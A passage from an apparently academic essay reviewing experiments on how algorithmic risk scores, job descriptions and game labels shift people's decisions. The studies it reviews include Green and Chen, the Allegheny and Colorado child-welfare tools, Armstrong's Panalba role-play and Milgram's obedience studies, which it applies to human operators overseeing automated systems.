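To estimate the effect of these shifts on a larger population, Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 loan applicants and a similar number of defendants. Without the score, participants would have rejected 22.2 per cent of the applicants. If the score had changed only their beliefs, rejections would have fallen to 14.9 per cent, because people who saw it thought the applicants much less likely to default. When the simulation also included the change in their decision curve, rejections rose to 23.2 per cent.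 Green and Chen therefore attribute the extra 8.3 percentage points to the change in how people weighed the risk.

The changed curve made participants more lenient on average, but more so towards white defendants. It lowered the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants had higher rates of missed court dates and new arrests in the records behind the scores, which Green and Chen attribute partly to past and present discrimination. A rule that depends more heavily on risk will therefore favour Black defendants less.

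Participants did not seem to notice any change. Green and Chen asked the people who had made decisions to divide 100 points among four considerations according to how much a decision-maker should value each. In the loans setting, the likelihood of repayment received an average of 39 points from people who had seen the score and 41 from people who hadn't. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. On a separate question, people who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. These answers could be a case of what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep the values they profess but apply them differently, but we would also expect them if people's values hadn't changed at all.

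### Rejecting the riskiest fifth

The loans result has a simpler possible explanation. Participants may have rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, however risky that fifth was, perhaps because they assumed the programme couldn't fund everybody. Or they may have had little idea what a 30 per cent risk of default means, and so judged each applicant against the others. Either way, they could have produced Green and Chen's result without caring any more about risk than before.

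Suppose a participant perceives the risks of five applicants as 24, 31, 38, 45 and 54 per cent without the score, and rejects only the riskiest. If the score lowers every estimate by 14 points, to 10, 17, 24, 31 and 40, the participant still rejects the same applicant, who is now at 40. A researcher who plots decisions against perceived risk would see an approval at 45 without the score and a rejection at 40 with it, and could conclude that the participant had become more averse to risk.

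The average results are close to what would happen if people rejected a fixed share of loan applications. The score lowered the perceived risk of applicants from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the proportion of applications that participants rejected barely changed, from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent. On Green and Chen's interpretation, participants became more averse to risk by almost exactly enough to offset the fall in perceived risk. A fixed rejection rate would explain the result without this coincidence.

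The published coefficients allow a closer check. If only an applicant's position relative to the others matters, an applicant at 30 per cent should fare the same when people see the score as one at 44.2 per cent when they don't. The last column of this table uses that assumption in the equation for people who didn't see the score.

| Perceived risk | Rejected, no score | Rejected, score shown | Predicted by a relative cutoff |
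|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| 40% | 14.7% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

The match is good over the range that covers nearly all the estimates made with the score. This calculation analyzes the published figures, and Green and Chen did not test the explanation behind it. A relative cutoff could account for almost the whole loans effect, but the calculation does not show that participants used one.

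The paper's appendix doesn't rule out a relative cutoff either. It considers four other explanations: that the score made people more confident in their estimates, that it affected estimators and deciders differently, that it only added noise, and that it changed their view of something other than risk, such as the benefits of a loan. Some of the arguments against these explanations don't work against a relative cutoff. For example, Green and Chen find it implausible that greater confidence that an applicant has zero risk of default would double the rejection rate. With a relative cutoff, however, an applicant estimated at zero with the score is the counterpart of one estimated at 14 per cent without it.

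They also note that the score lowered the perceived risk of 92.3 per cent of applicants, yet only about half of those became less likely to be rejected. A relative cutoff would also produce this result, because an applicant whose estimate falls by less than other people's moves up the risk ranking. Green and Chen's regression line implies that an applicant whose perceived risk fell by 10 points would be 2.8 points more likely to be rejected, while one whose perceived risk fell by 20 points would be slightly less likely to be rejected.

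Researchers could test the idea by telling people who don't see a score that only about 15 per cent of the borrowers in the experiment's sample defaulted. That would correct their overestimate without putting a risk figure beside each applicant. If they still rejected about a fifth, the display of individual scores couldn't be the cause. The existing data might also help, because a participant has nobody to compare with the first applicant. A relative cutoff should therefore have less effect on the earliest decisions, unless people arrive with a share to reject already in mind.

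Even if the objection is right, Green and Chen's practical warning still holds. Participants learned that the applicants were safer than they had thought, but didn't approve more loans. An agency that introduced a score in the hope of lending to more people would be disappointed whether its staff had become more cautious or had kept to their usual rejection rate. The explanation matters for goal adoption, though, because only greater caution would be a change in how they weigh harms.

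### The steeper pretrial curve

A relative cutoff can't explain the pretrial result in the same way, because the score lowered the average perceived risk of defendants by less than two points. But the perceived risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release a defendant hardly changed either. Calculated from the coefficients, it was about 46 per cent without the score and about 45 per cent with it. If participants had come to care more about preventing missed court dates and new arrests, relative to a defendant's liberty, they should have started detaining people at a clearly lower perceived risk. Instead, they more consistently released defendants below roughly the same threshold and detained those above it.

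One reason could be that the score brought people's estimates closer together. Individual estimates for a given case typically differed from the average by about 22 points. Green and Chen assigned each decider the average, which could be far from what that person believed, and these errors make decisions look less sensitive to risk than they are. If people who saw the score agreed more closely, the errors would shrink and the curve would steepen, even if nobody's priorities had changed. This is again an inference, because Green and Chen don't report the spread of estimates separately for people who saw the score and those who didn't.

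Green and Chen discuss the related idea that participants became more confident. Participants' ratings of their own confidence did not change significantly, and Green and Chen argue that greater confidence would have the same effect anyway, because perceived risk would count for more in the decision. The effect on a defendant is the same, but a person who relies more on an estimate because it seems more trustworthy hasn't adopted the system's objective, and might rely on it less after learning that the score was unreliable.

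The experiment also leaves out two of the four tests set out at the start. It took belief into account and offered no incentive, but participants were not asked to judge similar cases later or outside the role. They made all their decisions in one session of about 19 minutes, and those in the score group saw the score each time.

### Ten seconds a case

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) gives further reasons for caution about experiments of this type. Its 531 participants, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, each judged 40 offenders from Pennsylvania. For each offender, they estimated the probability of rearrest within three years and answered yes or no to whether the person had been rearrested. They judged the first 14 offenders without a risk score and the other 26 with one.

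Participants' yes-or-no answers were often inconsistent with the probabilities they gave. They frequently answered yes for offenders whose risk they had put well below 50 per cent. Some participants gave provisional answers before seeing the score and could then revise them. These participants moved their probabilities substantially towards the score but rarely changed a yes or a no to match it.

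This resembles the loans result, in which estimates fell but decisions didn't change. Fogliato and colleagues, however, asked only about facts. Their participants weren't deciding about anyone's loan or liberty, so a change in how they valued those things can't explain why their probability estimates moved and their yes-or-no answers didn't. People may treat a percentage and a verdict as only loosely connected, in which case a change in the relationship between them is weak evidence that values have changed.

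Participants also worked fast, with a median of 10 seconds per case and an average of 15, and took long breaks in between. Fogliato and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor measure of effort, because even careful participants were often wrong. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey had already failed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions. Green and Chen's participants had longer, but even if they had spent all 19 minutes on their 30 decisions, they would have averaged under 40 seconds per decision.

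Experiments with laypeople have also produced conflicting results. Green and Chen found that a score raised people's estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues later looked for the same effect and did not find it.

Their last objection is that participants who predict an arrest need to consider only its likelihood, whereas a judge passing sentence also has to consider what the offender did. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real sentencing decisions and found that these depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the risk of reoffending. Participants in Green and Chen's study did have to weigh competing aims, but they read about those aims in a tutorial and then saw mainly the facts used to calculate the score. A loan file, for example, gave the applicant's income and credit rating but not the need for the loan, such as a leaking roof.

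Green and Chen accept that their lay participants aren't judges. But they argue that judges and financial professionals are prone to many of the same biases, and that it is better to find problems in a cheap experiment than after a government has adopted a score. These are good reasons to run such experiments, but researchers still have to check separately how professionals behave.

### A score with a fault in it

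In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the call screeners on its child-protection hotline, who decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool summarises hundreds of items of administrative data as a number from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether the child will be the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

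For some time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the tool, so it showed the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score the screener saw with the score the tool should have produced.

After the tool was introduced, the screeners investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk and moderate ones. But they investigated only 66 per cent of the cases marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were also good at spotting danger the score had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

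The proportion of all reports that the screeners chose to investigate stayed at around 45 per cent, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency's capacity. The screeners have to use a relative cutoff because the agency can visit only so many families and must pick the most urgent. A score that made every family look safer would not lead it to make fewer visits. Anyone who used Green and Chen's method of plotting decisions against perceived risk could therefore mistake the effect of having a fixed number of investigators for a change in the screeners' values.

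In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the data and qualified some of these findings. The fault had not affected families at random, and those whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than their corrected scores indicated. They were more likely to receive services after an investigation, so the screeners had apparently noticed real signs of risk. The evidence on mistaken flags is thin because there were only 41 such cases. Screeners investigated these more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. This may reflect some automation bias when screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

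The longer paper also raises the possibility of a weight change. After the tool arrived, screeners became more likely to investigate families who belonged in the mandatory range, even when the fault had hidden the flag. The need for a supervisor's approval can't explain those cases. Most of them still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to alert the screeners. But the paper suggests, citing Green and Chen, that the tool may also have shifted the screeners' criteria and made them pay more attention to signs of risk in a family's history. Screeners may instead have learned from the tool that history predicts risk better than they had thought, which would be a belief change. Nobody recorded the screeners' own estimates of the risk, so the data can't distinguish a weight change from a belief change.

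The screeners' criteria may have changed, but they didn't simply follow the tool's ranking. Both before and after its introduction, they investigated reports about Black children at a rate about 9 percentage points higher than other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of families strictly in order of score, the gap would have been about 15 points. Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

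*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) describes workers who thought their tool predicted the wrong thing. Screeners want to know whether a visit would help a child now, but the tool forecasts whether there will be a placement in the next couple of years. A more accurate forecast wouldn't resolve this objection. Screeners who raise it have understood the system's objective and declined to adopt it.

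### Less harm without following the score

A randomised trial in Colorado gives the best evidence that professionals can use a score without adopting its objective. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months, during which the tool displayed scores only for randomly selected families.

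The teams looked up the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.068). A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant at that level (p = 0.046).

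At each level of the score, the teams investigated about the same proportion of families whether or not they could see it, and the total number of investigations did not rise. If the teams had adopted the tool's objective, they should have investigated more of the children with high scores. Seeing the score did change which families they chose within each level. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy.

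Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could think more about the new allegation, which the tool didn't take into account. Grimon and Mills also suggest that workers distinguished a child's level of risk from how much an investigation would help. Almost a third of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the past year, so another might have achieved little. The trial did not directly measure workers' estimates or priorities, but this interpretation fits the outcomes better than the idea that the teams ignored the tool.

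The county had taken several precautions. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but did not penalise anyone who disregarded it. Before the trial, workers practised on examples that showed why the score alone couldn't decide a case. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, while a long history doesn't justify one if the new report describes nothing abusive. Someone also read the whole report aloud before anyone looked up the score. When the trial ended, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised a family's past and did not cover every kind of future risk.

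### Judges and a pretrial score

Judges also have their own aims, which are not always more lenient than the score. According to the research that Green and Chen review, judges in many parts of the United States often override recommendations to release defendants, and detain far more people than the scores' designers expected. Ethnographers have found that judges often resist the scores because they dislike the idea that a tool might replace or monitor them. Judges who resist in this way are unlikely to adopt the score's objective, but defendants don't necessarily benefit.

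Field experiments can compare a judge's decisions with and without a score. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyse one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers provided a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. Cases entered the experiment over 30 months from 2017 to 2019 (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). The assessment rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. Judges used it at a first hearing, where they could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail.

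These decisions have real consequences, unlike those in Green and Chen's experiment. But the comparison has the same weakness as the early studies with law students. If a judge requires cash bail more often after seeing the score, we can't tell whether the judge now estimates the risk as higher or has become less concerned about detention. Even identical bail rates would not prove that the score had no influence, because a lower estimate of the risk could offset a greater reluctance to take it. Grimon and Mills add that the analysis covers only one judge, whose habits may not be typical.

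A similar trial in Utah suggests a way to combine the two approaches. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that judges there made the first decision about release from a written file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, the police statement, any criminal record that the judge chose to look up and, in one of the experiment's two conditions, the score. The researchers could see everything that the judge had seen, so they could give the same files to other judges and ask them only to estimate the risk, as Green and Chen did with laypeople. They could then test whether judges who see the score decide differently than judges who don't at the same perceived risk. They would also need to vary the mix of cases to detect a relative cutoff.

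### Experience, context and discretion

The professionals in these studies had several things that the online participants lacked, including information from outside the score. Allegheny's screeners could listen to the caller and look up the original records, which were still correct when the tool had misread them. Green and Chen's participants saw almost nothing that the model hadn't already used, so they had little basis for disagreeing with its prediction about a particular person.

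Professionals also have a settled idea of what their work is for. A child-welfare team knows before it opens a file that its job is to protect children within limits set by law, and that a forecast of foster care is only one aid in doing so. Someone who learned about government loans from a short tutorial has much less to weigh against a displayed score. Like the professionals, the jacket workers and journalists had another standard by which to judge their figures.

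People with discretion can act on that standard. In Colorado, workers could disregard the score without having to explain why. In Allegheny County, workers sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to disregard it, and the clearest hint of over-reliance comes from those cases. However, the two counties differ in many other ways, and neither study varied how much discretion workers had.

Experience from before the tool may matter most, and it may be lost as staff change. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny screeners had learned to assess families before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired afterwards would catch its mistakes as well. The same question applies to the screeners' aims. Someone who has handled hundreds of calls without a score has learned what makes a case urgent and can notice when the tool omits it. A new recruit who sees the score from the first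 day may learn what counts as urgent partly from the tool.

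## How a role description changes what people accept for others

New recruits also learn their priorities from their job descriptions. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) tested how much such a description affects decisions about a profitable product that kills some of its users. Almost everyone who read about the case as an outsider condemned the company's decision, but most of the groups that role-played its board made the same decision.

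### The drug company's board

Armstrong based the exercise on Panalba, an antibiotic that the Upjohn company sold in the United States until 1970. Players read that it was August 1969 and that Panalba brought in about $18 million a year, 12 per cent of the company's US gross income. Scientists estimated that it caused 14 to 22 deaths a year, which were unnecessary because competitors sold drugs that worked equally well, cost about the same and did no serious harm. A panel of impartial experts had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to impose one. The company could expect bad publicity to do little lasting damage to its other products.

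Seven players formed a board and had 45 minutes to choose one of five options. Armstrong invented a loss for each option, in millions of dollars, to make the conflict between the company and its customers obvious:

| Decision | Stockholders | Customers | Employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the drug immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production, sell existing stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
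| Stop promotion, supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| Keep marketing until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Keep marketing and block the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

Blocking the ban leads to the smallest loss for stockholders but the largest total loss. Compared with a recall, it saves stockholders and employees 17.8 million and costs customers 33.8 million. The customers' losses represent uncompensated deaths and illnesses.

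Suppose directors count the losses of stockholders and employees in full but multiply customers' losses by a weight, w. The total loss is then 22.0 for a recall and 4.2 + 33.8w for blocking the ban. To keep the loss smaller, directors should block the ban if w is below about 0.53 and recall the drug if it is higher. The three compromises are almost never best.

### What the boards decided

Armstrong varied what players read about a director's duty. The control groups read nothing about it. In a second version, the board had passed a resolution in 1950 to represent the stockholders by maximising profits. In a third, the resolution committed the board to consider everyone who contributed to the firm, including customers and employees. In the fourth, representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community replaced four of the seven directors. Groups in the last two versions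 also saw the losses to customers and employees, while groups in the second saw only the stockholders' losses.

| Version | Groups | Blocked the ban | Compromised | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty (control) | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all contributors | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

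Across the last two versions, 22 per cent of the 116 groups blocked the ban.

Nobody had told the control groups to maximise profits, yet they blocked the ban about as often as the groups with an explicit duty to stockholders. Armstrong concludes that players already assumed that directors serve stockholders. If so, they supplied the goal themselves when they took on the role of a board.

However, the role sheets also gave the control groups beliefs and interests that favored the drug. The vice chairman had launched Panalba and believed that it was good for patients. The stockholder was a doctor who had prescribed it for years and seen nothing wrong with it. Two other directors owned 20,000 and 25,000 shares. The president had two ways to stop the ban, an injunction from a friendly judge and political pressure on the official above the FDA. None of the roles represented patients. In terms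 of the warehouse manager's rule, the sheets lowered the perceived risk, p, and added an imaginary personal gain, s. Either change could lead a board to fight the ban even if its members cared about patients as much as before.

The third version avoids this problem because its players had the same shares, opinions and suggestions as the control groups. Only the paragraph about the board's duty and the information about losses differed. The drop from 76 to 23 per cent between the second and third versions is therefore the experiment's best evidence that a role description can change how people weigh harm to others.

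Even so, most boards with the wider duty did not recall the drug. If they had given everyone's interests equal weight, a recall would have been the best option by 6.4 million dollars. Compromises were popular, which suggests that members bargained, and seven people who disagree may settle on an option that none of them thinks best. A board's decision is therefore a poor guide to how much weight each member gave to different people's interests.

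### Showing the board its victims' losses

Armstrong also tested whether seeing customers' losses would make boards more careful without the wider duty. Among the control groups, 30 saw only the stockholders' losses and 24 saw everyone's. Armstrong expected seeing everyone's losses to help, partly because participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had obeyed less when they could hear their victim. Instead, the groups that saw everyone's losses tended to make slightly worse choices for customers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

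With so few groups, Armstrong could have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation suggests that a drop of up to about 20 percentage points in the share of boards blocking the ban might have gone undetected, but a drop as large as the one in the third version would have been hard to miss.

The warehouse manager's rule suggests why the figures might work only together with the duty. The harm enters the decision as h·p·H, so better information about its size matters in proportion to h, the weight a person gives the harm. Suppose directors guess that blocking the ban would cost customers 10 million, then learn that the figure is 33.8 million. If they give the harm full weight, the correction adds 23.8 million to the cost of blocking the ban, enough to make a recall the better choice. If they give it a tenth of that weight, the correction adds only about 2.4 million, and they still block the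 ban.

Armstrong reports that neither the figures nor the wider duty worked alone, but gives results only for the figures. The paper contains no count of decisions by boards that had a duty to customers but no information about customers' losses. It therefore supports the warning that figures about victims may achieve little when the job includes no duty to them, but it doesn't show how much adding that duty would achieve without the figures.

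### Adopting the goal or playing a part

To see how outsiders judged the case, Armstrong gave 71 faculty members, managers and students a questionnaire that described it and explained that Upjohn had fought the ban. Ninety-seven per cent called the decision socially irresponsible, and the rest had no opinion. Only 2 per cent said that, as chairman, they would have made the same decision.

These respondents had also imagined holding a position in the company, so a title is apparently not enough to make people block the ban. They had no role sheet, no colleagues to persuade them and no meeting. They answered questions about social responsibility, whereas Armstrong presented the board meeting as an exercise in handling a crisis. The gap between 2 and 79 per cent reflects all these differences.

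Another questionnaire compared players' views of a manager's job with their behaviour. Before the meeting, 268 players read descriptions of two managers, one who serves stockholders and one who serves all affected groups. They marked which they would follow on a scale from −2 (stockholders) to +2 (everyone). Of these players, 21 per cent leaned towards stockholders and 76 per cent towards everyone. After the meeting, the players used the same scale to describe how they had acted. Those in the control groups placed their behaviour 0.9 points closer to the stockholders' end than their original answer, and those with an explicit duty to stockholders 1.7 points closer. Those with a duty to everyone reported almost no difference.

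The players evidently knew they had acted differently from how they said they would, which fits playing a part better than a lasting change of mind. But Armstrong did not ask them afterwards which kind of manager they wanted to be, so we can't tell whether the meeting had changed their view. Some may also have started by giving an answer that made them look good, in which case the shift partly reflects the gap between what people say and what they do.

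Many players seemed troubled by their decision. Some changed their beliefs conveniently, misreading the information in ways that made the drug look less harmful. Others said they had only followed their role. Armstrong doubts this excuse because many players were much less willing to follow the role when it required them to consider everyone. They seem to have already had their own idea of how a director behaves.

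That idea may have led players to care about the stockholders during the meeting, as Kelman's account of identification would predict, and to stop caring when they left the room. Or they may have tried to behave as they thought a real director would, just as an actor can play a miser convincingly without valuing money. A chance to protect customers by giving up something of their own might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the exercise didn't offer players one.

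Some people also defend a narrow role without thinking that victims matter less. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) printed letters from readers of a magazine for company directors, who had considered the same case with the names changed. Dennis Livadas, a lawyer, would have kept marketing the drug until the ban. He argued that directors should pursue profit while the government protects the public: "Let each do its own job." A director who thinks this way may care about patients and rely on the regulator to look after them. Livadas also called blocking the ban socially responsible, but his argument is a poor defence of that decision, because blocking the ban would stop the regulator from doing its job.

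In the same article, an Upjohn spokesman defended the company mainly on the facts, saying that Panalba was a very useful medicine, that the FDA was wrong and that some thirty countries allowed the drug's sale. The real directors may therefore have believed they were helping patients. In the exercise, the experts' unanimous verdict made that belief harder to hold, though the role sheets of the vice chairman and the doctor encouraged it.

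### How far to trust the result

Armstrong recruited whoever was available, mostly students on management courses and executives on training programmes in ten countries. The classroom exercise affected nobody's health or job. The invented losses also made the choice much starker than most real ones, because directors rarely know in advance how much each group will lose under each option.

Armstrong ran about 40 per cent of the groups, so the players might have picked up what he hoped to find. Several checks count against this. In the control condition, Armstrong's 26 groups made similar decisions to the 31 groups run by others. In a follow-up survey of 32 control players, 90 per cent could not guess that the study concerned social irresponsibility. Sessions also included different versions of the exercise, so a biased presenter or an unusual class should have affected every version.

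The paper also does not explain how groups were assigned to versions. Its count of groups by country adds up to 319, but its main tables of decisions cover only 214, and it does not report what the other 105 decided. If those groups played versions that showed no effect, the published results could look more consistent than the full results.

All these results come from Armstrong's own project. In his teaching materials, *The Panalba Role Playing Case* (2004), Armstrong mentions much research on the case and invites players to compare themselves with earlier groups. A similar exercise by the economist Ariel Rubinstein provides independent evidence on the wider question. Participants play the vice president of a firm with falling profits and decide how many workers to lay off. They don't have to predict what another player will do.

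In *Large Effects of Small Cues* (2026), Snir, Levy and colleagues gave students in Israel and the United States a word-search puzzle before this exercise. Students who had searched for words such as "inflation" and "monopoly" laid off more workers than those who had searched for neutral words such as "umbrella". In a second experiment, students who had searched for words such as "solidarity" laid off fewer workers than those who had searched for neutral words. The effect was at least as large as the usual difference between economics students and other students.

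The puzzles contained no information about the firm, so they plausibly changed how students weighed profits against jobs. The change may have lasted only minutes, since Snir and colleagues note that such cues wear off quickly. The students also received no money for their choices, and several well-known psychology experiments of this kind have failed to replicate.

An earlier variation shows how people can act on an assigned role's imaginary incentives even when they have nothing to gain themselves. As Snir and colleagues recount, Brosig and others told participants in 2010 that the vice president was about to retire, and participants then laid off fewer workers. Without that information, they may have been protecting the career of a person who didn't exist. The directors' shares in the Panalba exercise could have worked in the same way.

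### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Renaming a situation can also change behaviour. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Half the players were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game", or Hebrew equivalents. The rules and payoffs were the same.

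Players cooperated much more in the Community Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews eleven experiments on such labels, reports a difference of 34.6 percentage points in a sample of 48 people. Acquaintances had predicted who would cooperate, but a player's reputation did not predict their choice, and the game's name had a much larger effect than the acquaintances expected.

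The name "Community Game" might make people cooperate more without making them care more about each other. It could instead change what they expect the other player to do, which matters to someone who cooperates only with cooperative people. Suppose a player is willing to cooperate if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so, and the name raises the player's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent. The player then cooperates, but cares about the other player's earnings as much as before.

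Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested this explanation with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". Cooperation was again higher in the Community Game, by 18.5 points among 448 people. The difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and so had no choice by the other to predict. It also disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done. If the name had made players want to cooperate more, the difference should have remained in both cases, so the results suggest that the name changed what players expected of each other.

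*Do people care about social context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar conclusion using dictator games, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with another. Since only one person acts, a label can work only by changing what that person wants. The labels made no difference in three large experiments.

Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) present evidence on the other side in *Rhetoric matters*, which also used dictator games. They argue that different descriptions bring different norms to mind, which then influence choices. If so, a name can matter even when there is nobody else's move to predict, because it suggests how a decent person behaves in that setting. This effect is hard to classify as either a belief change or a weight change, because a person might follow the norm out of conviction or to avoid disapproval.

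A name evidently doesn't have a fixed moral effect, since other experiments have found smaller effects, none at all or the reverse. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more to a common fund when the game was called the Wall Street Game, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the players' beliefs. A related paper, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), found the lowest contributions in one of the Community versions, mainly because the people who moved first gave less.

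The effect of a label may also take time to appear. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* compared four labels for a game among 188 people in Zurich. Each player received 20 points and decided how many to put into a fund that benefited a group of four. When players made the decision once, they contributed similar amounts under the Community and Wall Street labels. Over ten further rounds, with new groups each round, contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

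Before the game, a test measured how much players would give up to benefit a stranger, and scores differed little between the two label groups. But players who had scored as generous kept contributing in the Community Game and cut back sharply in the Wall Street Game. The study suggests that the Wall Street label led people to disregard the concern for others they had shown earlier. If so, they still had that concern but stopped applying it, which is close to Nguyen's application capture.

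However, each label had only two sessions, and players in a session reacted to one another from round to round. One or two selfish players early on could have lowered everyone's expectations, and then their contributions. Players in the Community Game expected more of each other over the ten rounds, so this experiment doesn't rule out the explanation based on beliefs.

### Applying this to operators

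These studies concern human institutions such as company boards, markets and communities, and none of the participants ran or monitored an automated system. The Panalba result would apply to the warehouse manager only if the manager treated the system's objective as a definition of the job, much as players assumed that a director's job is to serve stockholders. That assumption has a long history in law and business. A manager of a sorting line may have no comparable tradition, and may learn what the job is from a contract, a trainer or the screen.

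The effect would also have to occur in people who decide alone. The Panalba boards talked for up to 45 minutes, and members who wanted a recall may have given way to the others. A night manager isn't under that pressure, but has no colleagues present who might object. The effect would then have to persist through hundreds of decisions that injure real people, whereas the boards made one decision about imaginary patients.

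An overseer may be less likely than an operator to accept harm to others. Like the boards in Armstrong's third version, an overseer is already responsible for the people who might be hurt, so injury figures should be more useful to the overseer than to a manager responsible only for output. But this depends on how the overseer understands the job, and someone who hears every day that a good shift is one without stoppages may come to see the job as keeping the line moving.

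The label experiments are harder to apply to a manager overseeing software. If a name works by changing what players expect of each other, it should matter less here, because software doesn't choose whether to cooperate. The name could still change what the manager expects of colleagues. Someone whose job title is "final safety check" may examine a proposal more closely than someone who is "one of several reviewers", because the reviewer expects others to catch a mistake. That would be a change in belief, which the manager could correct by finding out how often the others catch mistakes.

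Researchers could test the Panalba result by giving operators the same proposals for faster settings under two job descriptions, one that mentions only parcels and one that also makes them responsible for the people lifting them. Half the operators under each description would see injury figures beside the parcel count. All of them would receive the same fixed pay and the same risk information in training, and would estimate the chance of injury for a sample of the proposals. One of the four groups would be responsible for the workers but see no injury figures, the combination missing from Armstrong's published results. If the Panalba pattern holds, showing injury figures would change few approvals among operators responsible only for parcels.

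## Authority, distance from the victim, and delegating to a machine

Unlike the people who played Panalba's directors, the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 operated a machine. Each sat at a control panel and pressed switches that seemed to give another man electric shocks. The stated purpose was to study memory, and the task took no account of how much the man suffered, so his suffering was a side effect in the sense used here.

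As Milgram explains in *Obedience to Authority*, he advertised for volunteers in New Haven and paid them $4 for an hour, plus 50 cents for the fare. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher tested him on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, the teacher announced a voltage and pressed the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The actor received no shocks. In the usual version he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, was screaming by 270 and fell silent after 330. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Teachers who refused kept their pay and were not punished.

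The panel had labels indicating the harm, from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". In pilot sessions where the learner did not protest, almost every participant still continued to the highest shock. Armstrong's boards had likewise not held back when they saw the customers' losses.

### Distance from the victim

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, list the results, including these:

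| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no voice | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, voice audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Partner gives the shocks, participant reads the test | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
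| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Hearing the learner's voice made almost no difference to obedience, perhaps because he already pounded on the wall in the version without it. Seeing him reduced obedience a lot, and having to hold his hand down seems to have reduced it further. The last row is evidence against cruelty as an explanation, since only one person in 40 went to the maximum when participants chose the shock level themselves.

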